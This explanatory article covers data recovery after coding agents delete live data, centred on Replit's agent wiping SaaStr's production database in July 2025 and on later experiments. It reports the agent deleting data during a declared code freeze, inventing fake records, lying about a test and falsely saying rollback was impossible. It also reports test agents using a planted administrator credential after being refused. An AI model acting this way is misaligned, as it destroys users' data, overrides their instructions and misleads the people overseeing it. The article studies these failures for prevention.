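# Recovery After Coding Agents Delete Databases, Files or Live Infrastructure

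## What makes a deleted database or file recoverable

A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes code, runs commands and acts on the results. Since July 2025, users have reported agents that deleted live databases, wiped files on personal computers and destroyed cloud infrastructure. Only some of the data was recovered. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reviews three of the database cases and concludes that a layer the agent could not reach saved the data each time.

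### What a coding agent can reach

A coding agent can delete things, unlike a chatbot that only produces text, because its developers have connected the model to tools. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a typical example. According to the company's documentation, *How Claude Code works*, it can read and edit files in the folder where the user starts it, and other files with permission. It can also use the terminal: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." A developer can use the command line to erase a folder, drop a database table or delete cloud servers. The agent repeatedly gathers information, acts and checks the result, and it can take dozens of actions before the person types anything further.

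Access to files, databases and cloud services depends on credentials, not on who typed the command. A credential may be the user's login, a database password or an API token, which is a secret string that lets a program act on a service with the rights attached to it. So an agent on a developer's laptop has roughly the developer's powers, whether or not the task requires them. It may also find a credential nobody gave it, for example in a configuration file it reads while looking for something else.

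Kaya and colleagues tested this with small open-weight models. They gave each agent a restricted database login and planted an administrator's credential in one of the application's tables. Agents used the credential in 24 of 4,032 trials, but most never came across it. Qwen3.5-9B saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them, mostly after the database had refused a request made under its own login. They made this count after the fact, and it covers a handful of small models, so the rate is weak evidence about the commercial agents in the cases. The usual defence is least privilege, which means giving a program only the rights its task needs. It works only if the program can't find a stronger credential.

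Coding tools have their own checks on individual actions. As of November 2026, Claude Code normally starts in a mode in which a second model reviews most actions and blocks those that look risky. In its manual mode, the program asks the user before it edits a file or runs a command. Neither check limits what a command can do once it runs. Anthropic warns that an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can, and recommends a sandbox, a restriction that the operating system enforces, to anyone who wants a firm boundary.

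### Production, staging and development

Software teams keep several copies of the same system so that they can make mistakes safely. The production environment is the live system and the data that users depend on. The development environment is a copy for building and testing, and losing it harms no users. Many teams also run a staging environment, a copy of the live system for a last test before release.

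The separation between staging and production depends on the credentials. If one login opens both, an agent told to empty staging can wipe production by getting one name wrong. In tests by Kaya and colleagues, some agents trying to wipe staging on the database Valkey wiped the live data instead, because every connection opened in production.

### Snapshots, change logs and soft delete

The simplest safeguard is a snapshot, a complete copy of a database or disk at one moment. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, takes snapshots automatically for customers of its managed database service, Amazon RDS. According to AWS's *Introduction to backups*, each snapshot covers the entire database server, but those after the first store only what has changed since the previous one. A snapshot does not include anything users wrote after it was taken.

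The change log fills that gap. It is the database's ordered record of every write, and databases keep it mainly for another reason, to repair themselves after a crash. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*, part of the manual of a widely used open-source database, describes how an administrator can turn the log into a backup. The server writes it in files of 16 megabytes and recycles the old ones, so the administrator sets up a command that copies each full file to other storage first. With a snapshot and an unbroken run of log files, the administrator can then rebuild the database as it stood at any moment since the snapshot. This is point-in-time recovery, and by hand it goes like this:

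1. Stop the server and set its damaged data aside, above all the log files that the server has not yet copied away.
2. Put the last snapshot from before the mistake in place of the damaged data.
3. Set a stopping point, for example one minute before the deletion.
4. Start the server, which replays the log in order and halts at the stopping point.
5. Inspect the result before letting users back in, and start over if it is wrong.

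A restore should preserve the original database's log in case the chosen stopping point turns out to be wrong. In PostgreSQL's own example, somebody drops a table at 5:15 p.m. on Tuesday, notices at noon on Wednesday, and restores the database to 5:14 p.m. on Tuesday. Later they want something from Wednesday morning. They couldn't recover it if the restored server had overwritten the old log, so PostgreSQL numbers each restored history and keeps the logs separate. Amazon RDS avoids much of this danger by building the restored database on a new server and leaving the damaged one alone. AWS's *Restoring a DB instance to a specified time for Amazon RDS* explains that RDS copies the log to separate storage every five minutes, so a customer can restore to almost any moment within the backup retention period.

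With soft delete, the service marks data as deleted but keeps it for a fixed period in which the owner can restore it. Google Cloud's *Soft delete* describes how this works in the company's file storage. A deleted file disappears from ordinary listings, and nobody can read or change it. The owner can still list and restore it for seven days by default, after which the service removes it permanently. Customers can extend the period to as long as 90 days or switch the feature off. The restored file is as it was when deleted, so no changes need to be replayed.

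On a personal computer, the terminal's delete command typically bypasses the trash folder, so a deleted file can be recovered only if a copy exists in a backup, a version-control system or one of the coding tool's checkpoints, which are project states the tool saves automatically. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's checkpoints do not cover remote databases.

### One deletion, worked through

Suppose an online shop's database has a table of customers and a table of orders, and its last snapshot was taken at 02:00. At 15:00 an agent deletes the orders table. The rest of the website keeps running, so people continue to register and change their addresses. At 16:30 an employee notices that nobody can place an order.

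With the snapshot alone, the employee can restore the orders table only to its state at 02:00, losing 13 hours of orders. Restoring the snapshot over the live database would also return the undamaged customers table to 02:00, losing fourteen and a half hours of changes. Restoring to a second server and copying only the orders table across avoids losing the customer changes.

The employee restores the 02:00 snapshot, then uses the change log to replay every write from the next 13 hours, up to just before 15:00. This recovers the full orders table. The log is complete in this example because the server survived. If the agent had also deleted the server, the last few minutes of writes might not yet have reached separate storage.

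Restoring the database to 14:59 loses the legitimate writes made between 15:00 and 16:30, such as the record of a customer who registered at 15:40. One way to keep those writes is, again, to restore on a second server and copy the missing table back. Another is to replay the log but skip the deletion. The manual for MySQL, another common database, gives an example in *Point-in-Time Recovery Using Event Positions*, where somebody drops a table called "cats". The administrator finds that statement in the log between positions 232 and 355, replays the log up to 232, and resumes from 355. This also preserves a table called "dogs", which a user created about a minute and a half after the deletion. MySQL advises cutting the log at positions and using clock times only to find them, because cutting by time can miss entries.

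| What the employee does at 16:30 | Orders lost from before 15:00 | Other writes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Restores the snapshot over the live database | 13 hours | 14.5 hours |
| Restores the snapshot on a second server, copies the table back | 13 hours | none |
| Snapshot plus log to just before 15:00, over the live database | none | 1.5 hours |
| Snapshot plus log to just before 15:00 on a second server, copies the table back | none | none |
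| Snapshot plus log, skipping the deletion | none | none |

Even the last two rows slightly overstate the recovery. The orders that customers tried to place after 15:00 failed and the database never recorded them, so no backup can return them. If the agent had emptied the table instead of removing it, the shop would have kept taking orders into the empty table, and the employee would have to merge those orders with the restored ones. Replaying past the deletion can also repeat later damage. If a scheduled job ran at 15:30 and closed the accounts of customers without orders, the replay may close them again.

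Waghmare and Sufi (2026) reproduced the conflict on a small scale in *Can You Undo It?*. They let an agent's tool edit a text file, made a later legitimate edit, and then restored the saved copy, which erased the later edit every time. A merge that removed only the agent's change kept the later edit when the two edits touched different paragraphs. When they touched the same line, the procedure stopped and left the file alone. The same loss occurred in a SQLite database, where removing a table the agent had created restored the database to its exact original state and destroyed a row added in the meantime. The experiments used a few synthetic fixtures and strictly sequential edits, so they show that a perfect restoration can lose data but not how often it does.

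Administrators describe an outcome like the shop's with two quantities. The recovery point is how much data the shop loses, which is 13 hours of orders with the snapshot alone and almost none with the log. The recovery time is how long the restoration takes. Organisations usually set targets for both in advance. NIST's *RPO*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines the recovery point objective as the moment to which an organisation must be able to recover its data after an outage. NIST's *RTO* defines the recovery time objective as the length of time that a system can spend in recovery before the organisation's work suffers. Improving one can worsen the other, since replaying the log recovers more data but takes longer, especially when the last snapshot is old. If the shop's restoration takes two hours, orders resume at 18:30, three and a half hours after the deletion, because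 nobody noticed it for the first hour and a half.

### Three conditions for recovery

The shop recovers because a copy exists, because the deletion did not reach it, and because someone notices before it expires.

The copy has to be complete, and a log alone rarely is, because the changes it records must be applied to the starting data. PostgreSQL can replay its log only on a copy of the database's files, not on an export made with pg_dump, its standard export tool. In tests by Kaya and colleagues, MySQL's log was switched on but could not rebuild the lost tables, because the test software had loaded the data with logging off and cleared the log before each trial.

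Whether a deletion also destroys a copy of the data depends on where the copy is stored and who has permission to delete it. A standby server that mirrors the live one is little help because it copies the deletion within moments. When a customer deletes an RDS server, AWS also deletes its automatic backups unless the customer asks to keep them, but leaves manual snapshots in place. Whoever sends the delete request makes that choice, and that may be an agent. Similarly, Google Cloud's soft delete cannot restore files after somebody deletes the whole project that contains them. Kaya and colleagues put a backup of the orders table in the same production database as the original, and in 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss, agents destroyed only that backup. One task asked agents to remove everything not on a list, and the list omitted the backup. In another, agents dropped the backup to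 free disk space.

A copy that the agent cannot access may also be inaccessible to the user. Waghmare and Sufi count a state as exactly restorable only if the party that made the mistake can write it back without help, and only if no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup that only the provider's staff can open fails the first condition. The user may still get the data back, but how long that takes depends on the provider's support staff.

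Recovery also depends on someone noticing the deletion before the backups expire. People will notice a missing orders table within minutes, but they may not notice that an agent has deleted three-year-old invoices until the accountant asks for them. The agent's own report can't be relied on to reveal the loss. In at least a fifth of the damaging trials that Kaya and colleagues ran, the agent left no usable account of what it had done. If a customer keeps the automatic backups of a deleted RDS server, the service makes no new ones, and the old ones expire one by one until none remain, according to AWS's *Retaining automated backups*. AWS therefore urges customers to take a final snapshot as well, which does not expire with the automatic backups.

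## July 2025: the Replit agent deletes SaaStr's production database

On July 18, 2025, Jason Lemkin announced on X that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his company's entire database. Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people starting software businesses. Replit is a California company whose customers build and run software in a web browser. Lemkin recovered his data within about a day, using a rollback that the agent had told him was impossible. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the case as *Incident 1152*.

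The main evidence is Lemkin's posts and screenshots, a later article on SaaStr's site, and a public reply from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events.

### The app and the code freeze

Lemkin was trying out "vibe coding", in which a person describes software in ordinary language and an AI writes it. He began posting about the project on July 11 and gave himself 30 days to produce a working app, according to Gil, in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*. Fast Company, whose interview with Masad is quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, describes the app as a front end for a database of business contacts, meaning the screens people would use to work with the data. Everything, including the database, ran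 on Replit. The agent used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack.

At first he was delighted with Replit. He called it the most addictive app he had ever used and reported spending $607.70 in three and a half days on top of a $25 monthly plan, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). According to the article on SaaStr's site, the work before the deletion took nine days and more than 100 hours, without a developer.

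Before the deletion, Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the code. Software teams can enforce a freeze by withdrawing people's permission to make changes, but on Replit, Lemkin could only type the instruction into the chat. The agent kept all its access to the code and the database. According to SaaStr's article, a true freeze is impossible within Replit's architecture. After recovering the data, Lemkin tried to impose another freeze, on July 20 according to The Register, and wrote that the agent broke it within seconds.

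Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* that a written prohibition is not a boundary if the system's tools and credentials still allow the forbidden action. They use the Replit case as one example of a loss that an insurer might have to assess.

### How Lemkin found the loss

According to Fast Company, Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code, and when he returned to the project the records were gone. In his first post about it, he wrote that there would be "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted his database since his last session. His posts show when he found the loss, but the deletion could have happened at any time since that session.

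He then asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent answered yes and listed what it had done wrong, including the loss of records for 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies. SaaStr's article repeats both figures, including the plus sign, so the company count may be a minimum. The roughly 2,400 records would have fit in an ordinary spreadsheet, and a recent export kept outside Replit would have made a rollback much less urgent.

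The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work". The app was nine days old, so if the claim is accurate, it must refer to the data. Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says* describes the executive records as the result of months of curation.

### What only the agent's messages support

The most repeated detail of the case, that the agent "panicked", comes from messages the agent wrote after Lemkin questioned it. Landymore's *AI-Powered Coding Assistant Deletes Company Database, Says Restoring It Is Impossible* quotes them at length. In them, the agent said it had seen empty database queries and then "panicked instead of thinking".

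When asked why it did something, a language model produces a plausible explanation that may not describe what caused the action. Torsten Volk, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, makes a similar point about vibe coding in general, saying that the model predicts what "sounds right". The agent's statement that it "panicked" is therefore poor evidence of what happened inside the system. So is its score of 95 out of 100 for the severity of its actions, which it gave because Lemkin asked for a number.

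The claim about empty queries matters more because a log could confirm it. If the queries came back empty before the agent ran its destructive command, either something had already removed the records or the agent was querying the wrong place. If the records were already gone, the command the agent took responsibility for may not have caused the loss. The agent's messages don't show which happened, and Lemkin's posts begin after the event.

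Other parts of the agent's account have better support. Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database while working in development. Lemkin says he ordered the freeze, although outsiders can't check its wording without his prompts. He also repeated the record counts under SaaStr's name, and he was in a position to know roughly how many contacts he had. Only the agent's own account supports the panic, the empty queries and the order in which it acted.

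### The 4,000 invented records

Many reports, including headlines in the Economic Times and Cybernews, linked the deletion to a second complaint, that the agent had invented about 4,000 people. Some readers thought the agent had invented them to hide the deletion. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident monitor entry with a summary marked as AI-generated, states that the agent fabricated data to cover up the error.

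Lemkin complained about fake data before he reported the deletion. In a post that TechTarget dates to July 17, he wrote that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and that it had lied about a unit test, a small automated check of one part of a program. Gil writes that the agent first invented people even earlier, on day four, and that it began overwriting SaaStr's actual database with fake entries. If that is right, some real records may have been damaged days before the deletion. The other accounts do not report the overwriting.

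The figure of 4,000 comes from a video that Lemkin posted on LinkedIn. The Register describes the video separately from the deletion, as an account of the agent's other errors, including creating a database of 4,000 records full of fictional people. It doesn't date that error. The agent might have made up the records during the first week's problems, or over the weekend after the recovery, when Lemkin was working on the app again. In either case, they were probably not meant to hide the deletion, because the deleted list had only 1,206 executives and Fast Company reports that Lemkin returned to find the records erased.

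SaaStr's article says the agent tried to conceal the deletion, but the deception it then describes is the false statement about rollback. That statement may be all Lemkin meant when he wrote that the agent "hid and lied about it". When he asked the agent directly whether it had deleted the data, it said it had.

The Register quotes Lemkin as saying in the video that he had told the agent eleven times in capital letters "not to do this". The quote comes immediately after a description of the invented people, which suggests that the warnings were about making them up. SaaStr's article instead says the eleven warnings were about code changes during the freeze, which is more likely because SaaStr is Lemkin's own company.

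The dates also vary, mostly by a day. Tom's Hardware places the discovery on day nine, which is July 18 if July 13 was day four, as TechTarget says. Gil places the deletion on day eight, which is also July 18 if counted from July 11, when Gil says Lemkin started posting. Tom's Hardware and Gil are therefore probably referring to the same Friday. The Register dates two of Lemkin's posts a day later than Landymore and TechTarget do, possibly because its newsroom is in a time zone well ahead of California. Its date for the recovery may also be a day late.

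| Date in 2025 | Event | Where accounts differ |
|---|---|---|
| July 13 or 14 | The agent invents people and overwrites parts of the app | Only Gil reports this for day four |
| July 16 | Lemkin calls Replit addictive, on his day seven | The Register has July 17 |
| July 17 | Lemkin complains of fake data, fake reports and a false test result | The Register has July 18 |
| July 17 to 18 | Lemkin finds the database empty and posts about it | Day eight for Gil, day nine for Tom's Hardware |
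| July 18 or 19 | Lemkin reports that the rollback worked | The Register has July 19 |
| July 20 | Masad replies in public | Gil has Monday, July 21 |
| Not dated | The agent creates the 4,000 fictional records | Known from the LinkedIn video |

### One database for building and for live use

The agent could destroy live data while working in development because the two shared a database. Lemkin edited and previewed his app in one place and published it with a click, so there appeared to be two versions, but both read from and wrote to the same tables. In its article, SaaStr wrote, "We never thought preview and dev databases would be … the same single database." This setup was not unique to Lemkin's project. According to a news summary, Briefly's *Replit makes vibe-y promise to prevent vibe coding disasters*, Replit later acknowledged that its apps had used one database for development and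 live data.

With this arrangement, ordinary development work could damage live data, because an agent that builds an app has to change the database as well as the code. *Looking at how Replit Agent handles databases*, published by Neon, the company that supplied Replit's databases, describes a user asking for an optional due date on a to-do list, which requires the agent to add a column to the table of tasks. This is a schema migration, a scripted change to the structure of a database, and a badly written one can delete data. On a development copy, that mistake would at worst delete sample tasks, but in Lemkin's project it would have affected his contacts.

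Running tests could also delete data, because test programs often empty a table first so that every run starts from the same state. According to The Register, Lemkin concluded on July 20 that Replit could not guarantee it would run a unit test without deleting a database.

The Stack calls the app a pet project, built quickly to see what Replit could do, and doubts that "production" is the right word for it. The objection has some force, because SaaStr's article describes an app that the company "was working to build" for its community and doesn't mention outside users who already depended on it. But Lemkin said the contacts were real, and Masad also called the database a production database. The case therefore shows how real data could be lost on Replit, but it provides little evidence of how such a loss affects a business already running on the platform.

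### The rollback that the agent ruled out

When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent told him that it had destroyed all the database versions and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. Both statements were wrong. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it restored the data.

Replit's public documentation at the time contradicted the agent. According to the company's quickstart guide, quoted by The Stack, a rollback returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and discards everything done since, "as well as any database changes". In its release notes of May 16, two months before the deletion, Replit (2025) had also announced "time travel" through a project's history.

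Soto (2025), in *Replit App History*, explains how this worked for Neon, the database company. Replit's agent set up a Neon database for each new app that needed to store data. Neon kept a history of every change to the data, typically for up to seven days. A rollback then went roughly as follows:

1. The user picks a checkpoint, and Replit asks Neon for a branch of the database at that moment. A branch is a second version that shares the unchanged data with the first, so Neon can create it without copying everything.
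2. Replit loads the code saved at the same checkpoint, along with what the agent had in its memory then.
3. The user can try out the old version as a preview, which does not touch the current app.
4. If the user goes ahead, Replit makes the branch the app's database in place of the current one.

Assuming Lemkin's app used this standard setup, the agent's claim to have destroyed all versions was unlikely to be true. Neon records a command that deletes rows or tables as one more change in its history and keeps the earlier states. The agent could empty the database, but the history was stored in a layer beneath it, which is the pattern that Kaya and colleagues noted.

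If Lemkin had believed the agent's false answer and started collecting his contacts again by hand, the seven-day history could have run out around July 25, making it impossible to restore the data. According to SaaStr's article, the false information "nearly prevented data recovery".

The shared database also made recovery simple. According to the quickstart guide, a rollback affected the user's entire development environment. Lemkin's live data was in that environment, so one click restored it with everything else. Replit has since separated live data from the development environment. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback now leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects it, and live data has its own restore procedure.

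A rollback of this kind also removes legitimate changes made after the checkpoint, as the snapshot restored over the online shop's live database did. It removes later code and conversation too. SaaStr's article does not identify the checkpoint Lemkin chose or what he lost by going back to it. He was one person building an app over nine days, so he probably lost a few hours of work.

Accounts also differ on who recovered the data. Lemkin credits the rollback, Gil says Lemkin retrieved the database himself, Fortune says he recovered it manually, and Fast Company says Replit recovered it. These could all describe one event, in which Lemkin started a recovery that Replit's system carried out. "Manually" may mean only that he did it without the agent. The OECD entry is wrong to call the data loss permanent.

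### Should Lemkin have checked?

The Stack called the affair a storm in a teacup and suggested that Lemkin had failed to read the manual, since the quickstart guide plainly covered database changes. He had accepted a language model's answer to a question that the vendor's documentation addressed.

Lemkin has conceded much of this. He told Fortune that all AIs "lie", that the deletion would have happened anyway, and that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's answer and found it was wrong. SaaStr's article also recommends that companies check an AI's claims about backups against a separate source.

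Still, the criticism is a little unfair to the user. Replit sold its service to people without programming experience as "the safest place for vibe coding", and the agent was the part of the product they talked to, so it was natural to ask it what the product could do. Masad acknowledged that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", so it could not look up Replit's recovery procedure. The guide also wasn't perfectly clear for this case. A reader who thought, as Lemkin did, that development and production were separate could take its reference to the "development environment" to mean that live data was not covered.

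The Stack's criticism also does not explain the deletion. A user who knew the manual thoroughly would have recovered sooner, perhaps within minutes, but the agent would still have been able to empty the database during a freeze.

### Masad's reply

Masad publicly confirmed the deletion on Replit's behalf on July 20, two days after Lemkin's post. He wrote that the Replit agent "in development deleted data from the production database", and called this unacceptable and something that should never be possible. He attributed the fault to the platform's design and did not blame Lemkin's instructions.

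Masad also wrote that Replit had worked over the weekend and had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. Staging environments were on the way, and the company was fixing the agent's access to documentation. In response to complaints about the code freeze, it was building a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Masad added that Replit had backups and a one-click restore of a project's entire state. Lemkin had by then used the rollback successfully, so this protection already existed.

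Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem to determine what had happened. He also gave Fast Company an interview, on July 22 according to *Twelve days into the experiment*, an anonymous web page from Audience Intelligence. Fast Company's article presents the episode as something short of a catastrophic software failure and as a warning that vibe coders may overestimate or misunderstand what their agents can do. It emphasizes the user's expectations more than Masad's post did.

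When Lemkin discovered the loss, he wrote that he would never trust Replit again, but he was using it the next day, and he greeted Masad's list with "Mega improvements - love it!" In its article, SaaStr welcomed the separate databases, which it said would have prevented the deletion, but doubted that a planning mode amounts to a real code freeze.

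## Separate development and production databases after July 2025, and an experiment on the cause

Within days of the SaaStr deletion, Replit began giving new apps two databases, one for building and one for live data. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported in July 2025 that the change was in public beta and linked it to the deletion.

### Replit's changes, July 2025 to June 2026

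*July 2025 Summaries* (2025), from Plushcap, a site that condenses company blogs, describes another Replit post from the same month. In it, Replit presented the separate databases together with checkpoints and rollback, which Lemkin had already used, and two changes that Masad had promised. These were an agent that consults the documentation before it answers and a planned chat-only mode.

Replit later released the chat-only mode as Plan Mode. PulseAugur, a site that collects the opening lines of company posts, quotes Replit describing it as a space for ideas, task lists and strategy where the agent doesn't change the code. The ordinary mode is now called Build mode. Plan Mode can serve as a code freeze only while the user stays in it.

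The separate databases took longer to reach everyone. According to Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*, Replit started with new apps and intended to extend the change to all users. According to Replit's current guide, *Development and production databases*, the company has hosted new development databases itself since December 4, 2025, on a system called Helium, instead of placing them with Neon. Replit is moving the old development databases to Helium automatically, once per app, when somebody opens the app in the editor.

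### How the two databases work now

As of November 2026, an app on the current system goes through these stages:

1. **Building.** Replit creates a development database with the app. The app's code finds it through `DATABASE_URL`, a setting that holds the database's address and password. In the workspace, which includes the terminal and the agent's sessions, this setting leads to the development database.
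2. **First publication.** Replit creates a production database, provided the development database contains data. The published app gets its own `DATABASE_URL` with a different value, so the same line of code opens test data in the workspace and live data on the web.
3. **Reading live data.** The agent can query production through a read replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date and that may lag by a moment. The agent can't change production. The owner can edit it by hand after switching on an editing option.
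4. **Changing the structure.** The agent adds and removes tables and columns in development. At the next publication, a program compares the two databases and writes the schema migration that would make production match. Replit flags changes that could remove data and offers a trial on a migrated copy of production. It applies the migration only after the owner approves.

The program in the last stage is an adapted version of drizzle-kit, a widely used migration tool. According to Plushcap's *Building production ready apps with automated database migrations on Replit*, Replit chose it as a deterministic method. It always produces the same statements from the same two structures, which a language model might not do. Because the comparison takes place only at publication, the agent can try several structures while building, and production receives only the final difference. The trial copy is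 a Neon branch, the same mechanism that made Lemkin's rollback quick.

This limit is enforced through credentials, whereas the code freeze was an instruction in a chat. If an agent now ran the command that emptied Lemkin's tables, it would empty the development database. Lemkin's contacts would have survived only if they were in production. A real customer list loaded before the app is published goes into the development database, which the agent can change.

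The move to Helium also made the development database somewhat harder to restore. On Neon, owners could restore it to any moment within its retention period, but on Helium they can restore it only to a checkpoint. If an owner imports a customer list and the agent deletes it before the next checkpoint, Replit has no copy to restore.

### Live data that the agent can still affect

Schema migrations are still the most direct way for the agent's work to affect live data. If the agent renames a column of customers' phone numbers from "phone" to "mobile", the numbers stay in place in development. When the owner publishes, production still has "phone" while development has "mobile", and comparing the two structures doesn't show whether the agent renamed a column or deleted one and added another, so Replit asks the owner. If the owner does not confirm the rename, the migration drops the old column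 and every phone number in it. Removing a table also deletes any rows it still holds, and changing a column's type can fail if the existing values don't convert.

The approval step helps if the owner understands the question, but many of Replit's customers have never written a database query. The trial copy is more useful to them because they can see in the app if a phone number is missing, but creating the copy is optional.

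The migration also does not copy triggers, which are small programs inside the database that run when data changes. If the agent builds a trigger that saves deleted rows to an archive table, the safeguard will work in testing but be missing in production.

The agent also writes the published app's code, which must be able to change the production database. A start-up routine that recreates the app's tables would delete test rows in the workspace and customers' rows once published. The read replica wouldn't prevent this because it restricts only the agent's own queries.

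Credentials stored in the project are another gap. Replit describes the read-only restriction for the production databases it manages, but an owner may have connected the app to an outside database, such as one hosted by Supabase, and saved its password in the project's secrets. If that password allows changes, code that the agent runs in the workspace may be able to use it to change live data, much as some agents in the tests by Kaya and colleagues used the administrator's credential they came across. Replit's database screen doesn't show such outside databases.

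Replit suggests two ways to find out which database an app uses. The owner can paste in a prompt that has the agent look for database settings, list the names of stored secrets and run a read-only query on production, or can compare the connection details of the published app and the production database by eye. Comparing them by eye seems safer, given Lemkin's experience with the agent's answer about rollback.

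Older apps may not have separate development and production databases. If an app's development database is still on Neon, Replit says the owner has to turn on "Create production database" when publishing. If the connection details for development and production contain the same endpoint identifier, both may still be using one database.

Under the Neon system, copying an app also copied its `DATABASE_URL`, so both apps and their published versions used the same data. An agent working on one person's app could in principle delete another person's live records. Replit shut down these shared databases on June 8, 2026. Replit's *Fix a published app using a shared database* warned owners to move their data before then or risk downtime and permanent data loss. It listed the affected apps as copies made from an app that had a database before January 9, 2026.

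The move can itself lose data. If the owner's data is only in the shared database, the owner exports it, deletes the old credential from the project, loads the export into the app's own development database, and publishes with an option that copies development data into production. Loading the export drops any matching tables before recreating them, and the copy to production overwrites any existing data. Records of customers who register between the export and the switch are saved in the old database, so Replit advises a maintenance window.

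### Restoring live data

Production has its own restore functions, according to Replit's *Data recovery*, and a checkpoint rollback never touches it.

| Method | What comes back | How far back | If the owner picks the wrong moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint rollback | Code, development database, agent's memory | Any checkpoint | Can roll forward again until new work begins |
| Point-in-time recovery | Production database | Any second in the past 7 days, by default | Can go further back, but not forward |
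| Daily backup | Production database | One copy a day, for 7 to 28 days depending on plan and setting | Replit's staff can retrieve the replaced data |
| Recovery after removal | A production database the owner removed | 7 days | Only Replit's staff can do it |

The first row reflects a recent change. In June 2026, according to Replit, a rollback included the database only if the owner selected it, while the newer guide lists the database among the things a rollback restores along with the code. Anyone with real data in development should read the confirmation dialog before confirming a rollback.

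Point-in-time recovery is on by default. Owners can shorten the recovery period to as little as six hours or turn the feature off, and the more expensive plans allow 28 days. It restores over the live database, so it also discards legitimate changes made after the chosen moment, as happened to the online shop.

It also makes mistakes harder to correct than plain PostgreSQL does, because PostgreSQL keeps each restored history separate so that an administrator can try again with an earlier or later time. If an agent's migration deletes the shop's orders at 15:00 and the owner mistypes 14:00 instead of 14:59, the owner cannot then go forward to recover the missing hour. Since the owner can always go further back, it is safer to start with the latest moment that might be good and move earlier if the damage is still there.

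Daily backups are a cheaper supplement that the owner has to switch on. Neon archives a production database after 24 hours without use, and Replit then skips the backups until somebody connects again. The skipped backups lose no data, because an idle database doesn't change. But if the database stays idle for longer than its backups are kept, it may have none left when somebody reconnects, and only point-in-time recovery protects it until the next backup.

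Restoring the database does not restore the app. Replit's *Production Databases* tells owners who also want the earlier app to roll back to a checkpoint and publish again. If the owner rolls back only the code, the development database loses any column the agent added since the checkpoint. Given how publishing is designed, it would then compare the two databases' structures and propose deleting that column and its data from production. Replit should flag the deletion, but an owner in an emergency might well approve it.

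### Lemkin's verdict

According to Tom's Hardware, Masad had said that the separation would "categorically" prevent a deletion like Lemkin's. That seems right for commands the agent sends straight to a production database managed by Replit, but the claim is too strong for deletions through a migration, the published code or a credential stored in the project.

In SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, Lemkin gave Replit "kudos (mostly)" for dealing with many of the problems within days. He counted five problems and called the shared database the biggest. He also asked whether people without a developer should release paid apps that hold customers' personal data. The later design does not settle that question, because the owner of a Replit app still has to judge a migration, notice a stray credential and choose which point to restore to. A software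 company would give those jobs to a developer.

### Rebuilding the deletion with and without the shared database

Masad and SaaStr both blamed the platform's design, but neither could rerun the week with separate development and production databases. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, using a system called ROGUE-AI that turns a published incident report into an experiment. Language-model agents find a report, check it against a primary source and build a small offline copy of the situation, which a model from another vendor reviews. After each session, ordinary code inspects the files and database rows to check whether the harm occurred, since an agent's own report may be wrong.

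Each rebuild comes in two versions. The incident version contains the hazard that the report blames, and the matched control differs only in lacking it. For a given model M, the effect of the hazard is

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

Here h is the harm, H is the hazard, and "do" means that the experimenter inserts or removes the hazard instead of observing where it occurs. If the two versions differ in nothing else, the difference between their rates of harm estimates the hazard's effect.

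In the Replit rebuild, an agent works in a sealed container under a system prompt that declares a code freeze. A user reports that the search for executives is broken in a demo application. According to the project's README, preview, tests and production share one database, and the test setup recreates the executives table in it. An agent that fixes the search and runs the tests to check its work therefore wipes 1,206 production records. In the control, the tests build their tables in a temporary database.

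Wang and colleagues report that the production rows were gone at the end of roughly half of the incident sessions. The rows survived in all 15 control sessions, but with so few sessions, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of harm in control sessions is still about 20%. GPT-5.6-luna later ran 30 more control sessions without harm.

The models differed widely. GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 66 incident sessions, GPT-5.6-sol wiped nothing in three, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped the rows in one of three. For the overall rate to be near half, the other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, must have wiped the rows in most or all of their sessions. Wang and colleagues also ran the rebuild in two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, with approval prompts switched off. Both stopped to ask for permission under the freeze in all three of their sessions.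 The shared database made the deletion possible in every session, but several models avoided it.

### Results across 108 rebuilds

ROGUE-AI rebuilt 96 incidents, including the Replit case, in 108 versions. Each of five models normally ran every condition three times. Some rebuilds also had versions with a defence from the incident report or the vendor's fix, such as separate production credentials or a confirmation step.

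| Model | Harm with the hazard | Harm in the controls | Harm with a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% | 6% |

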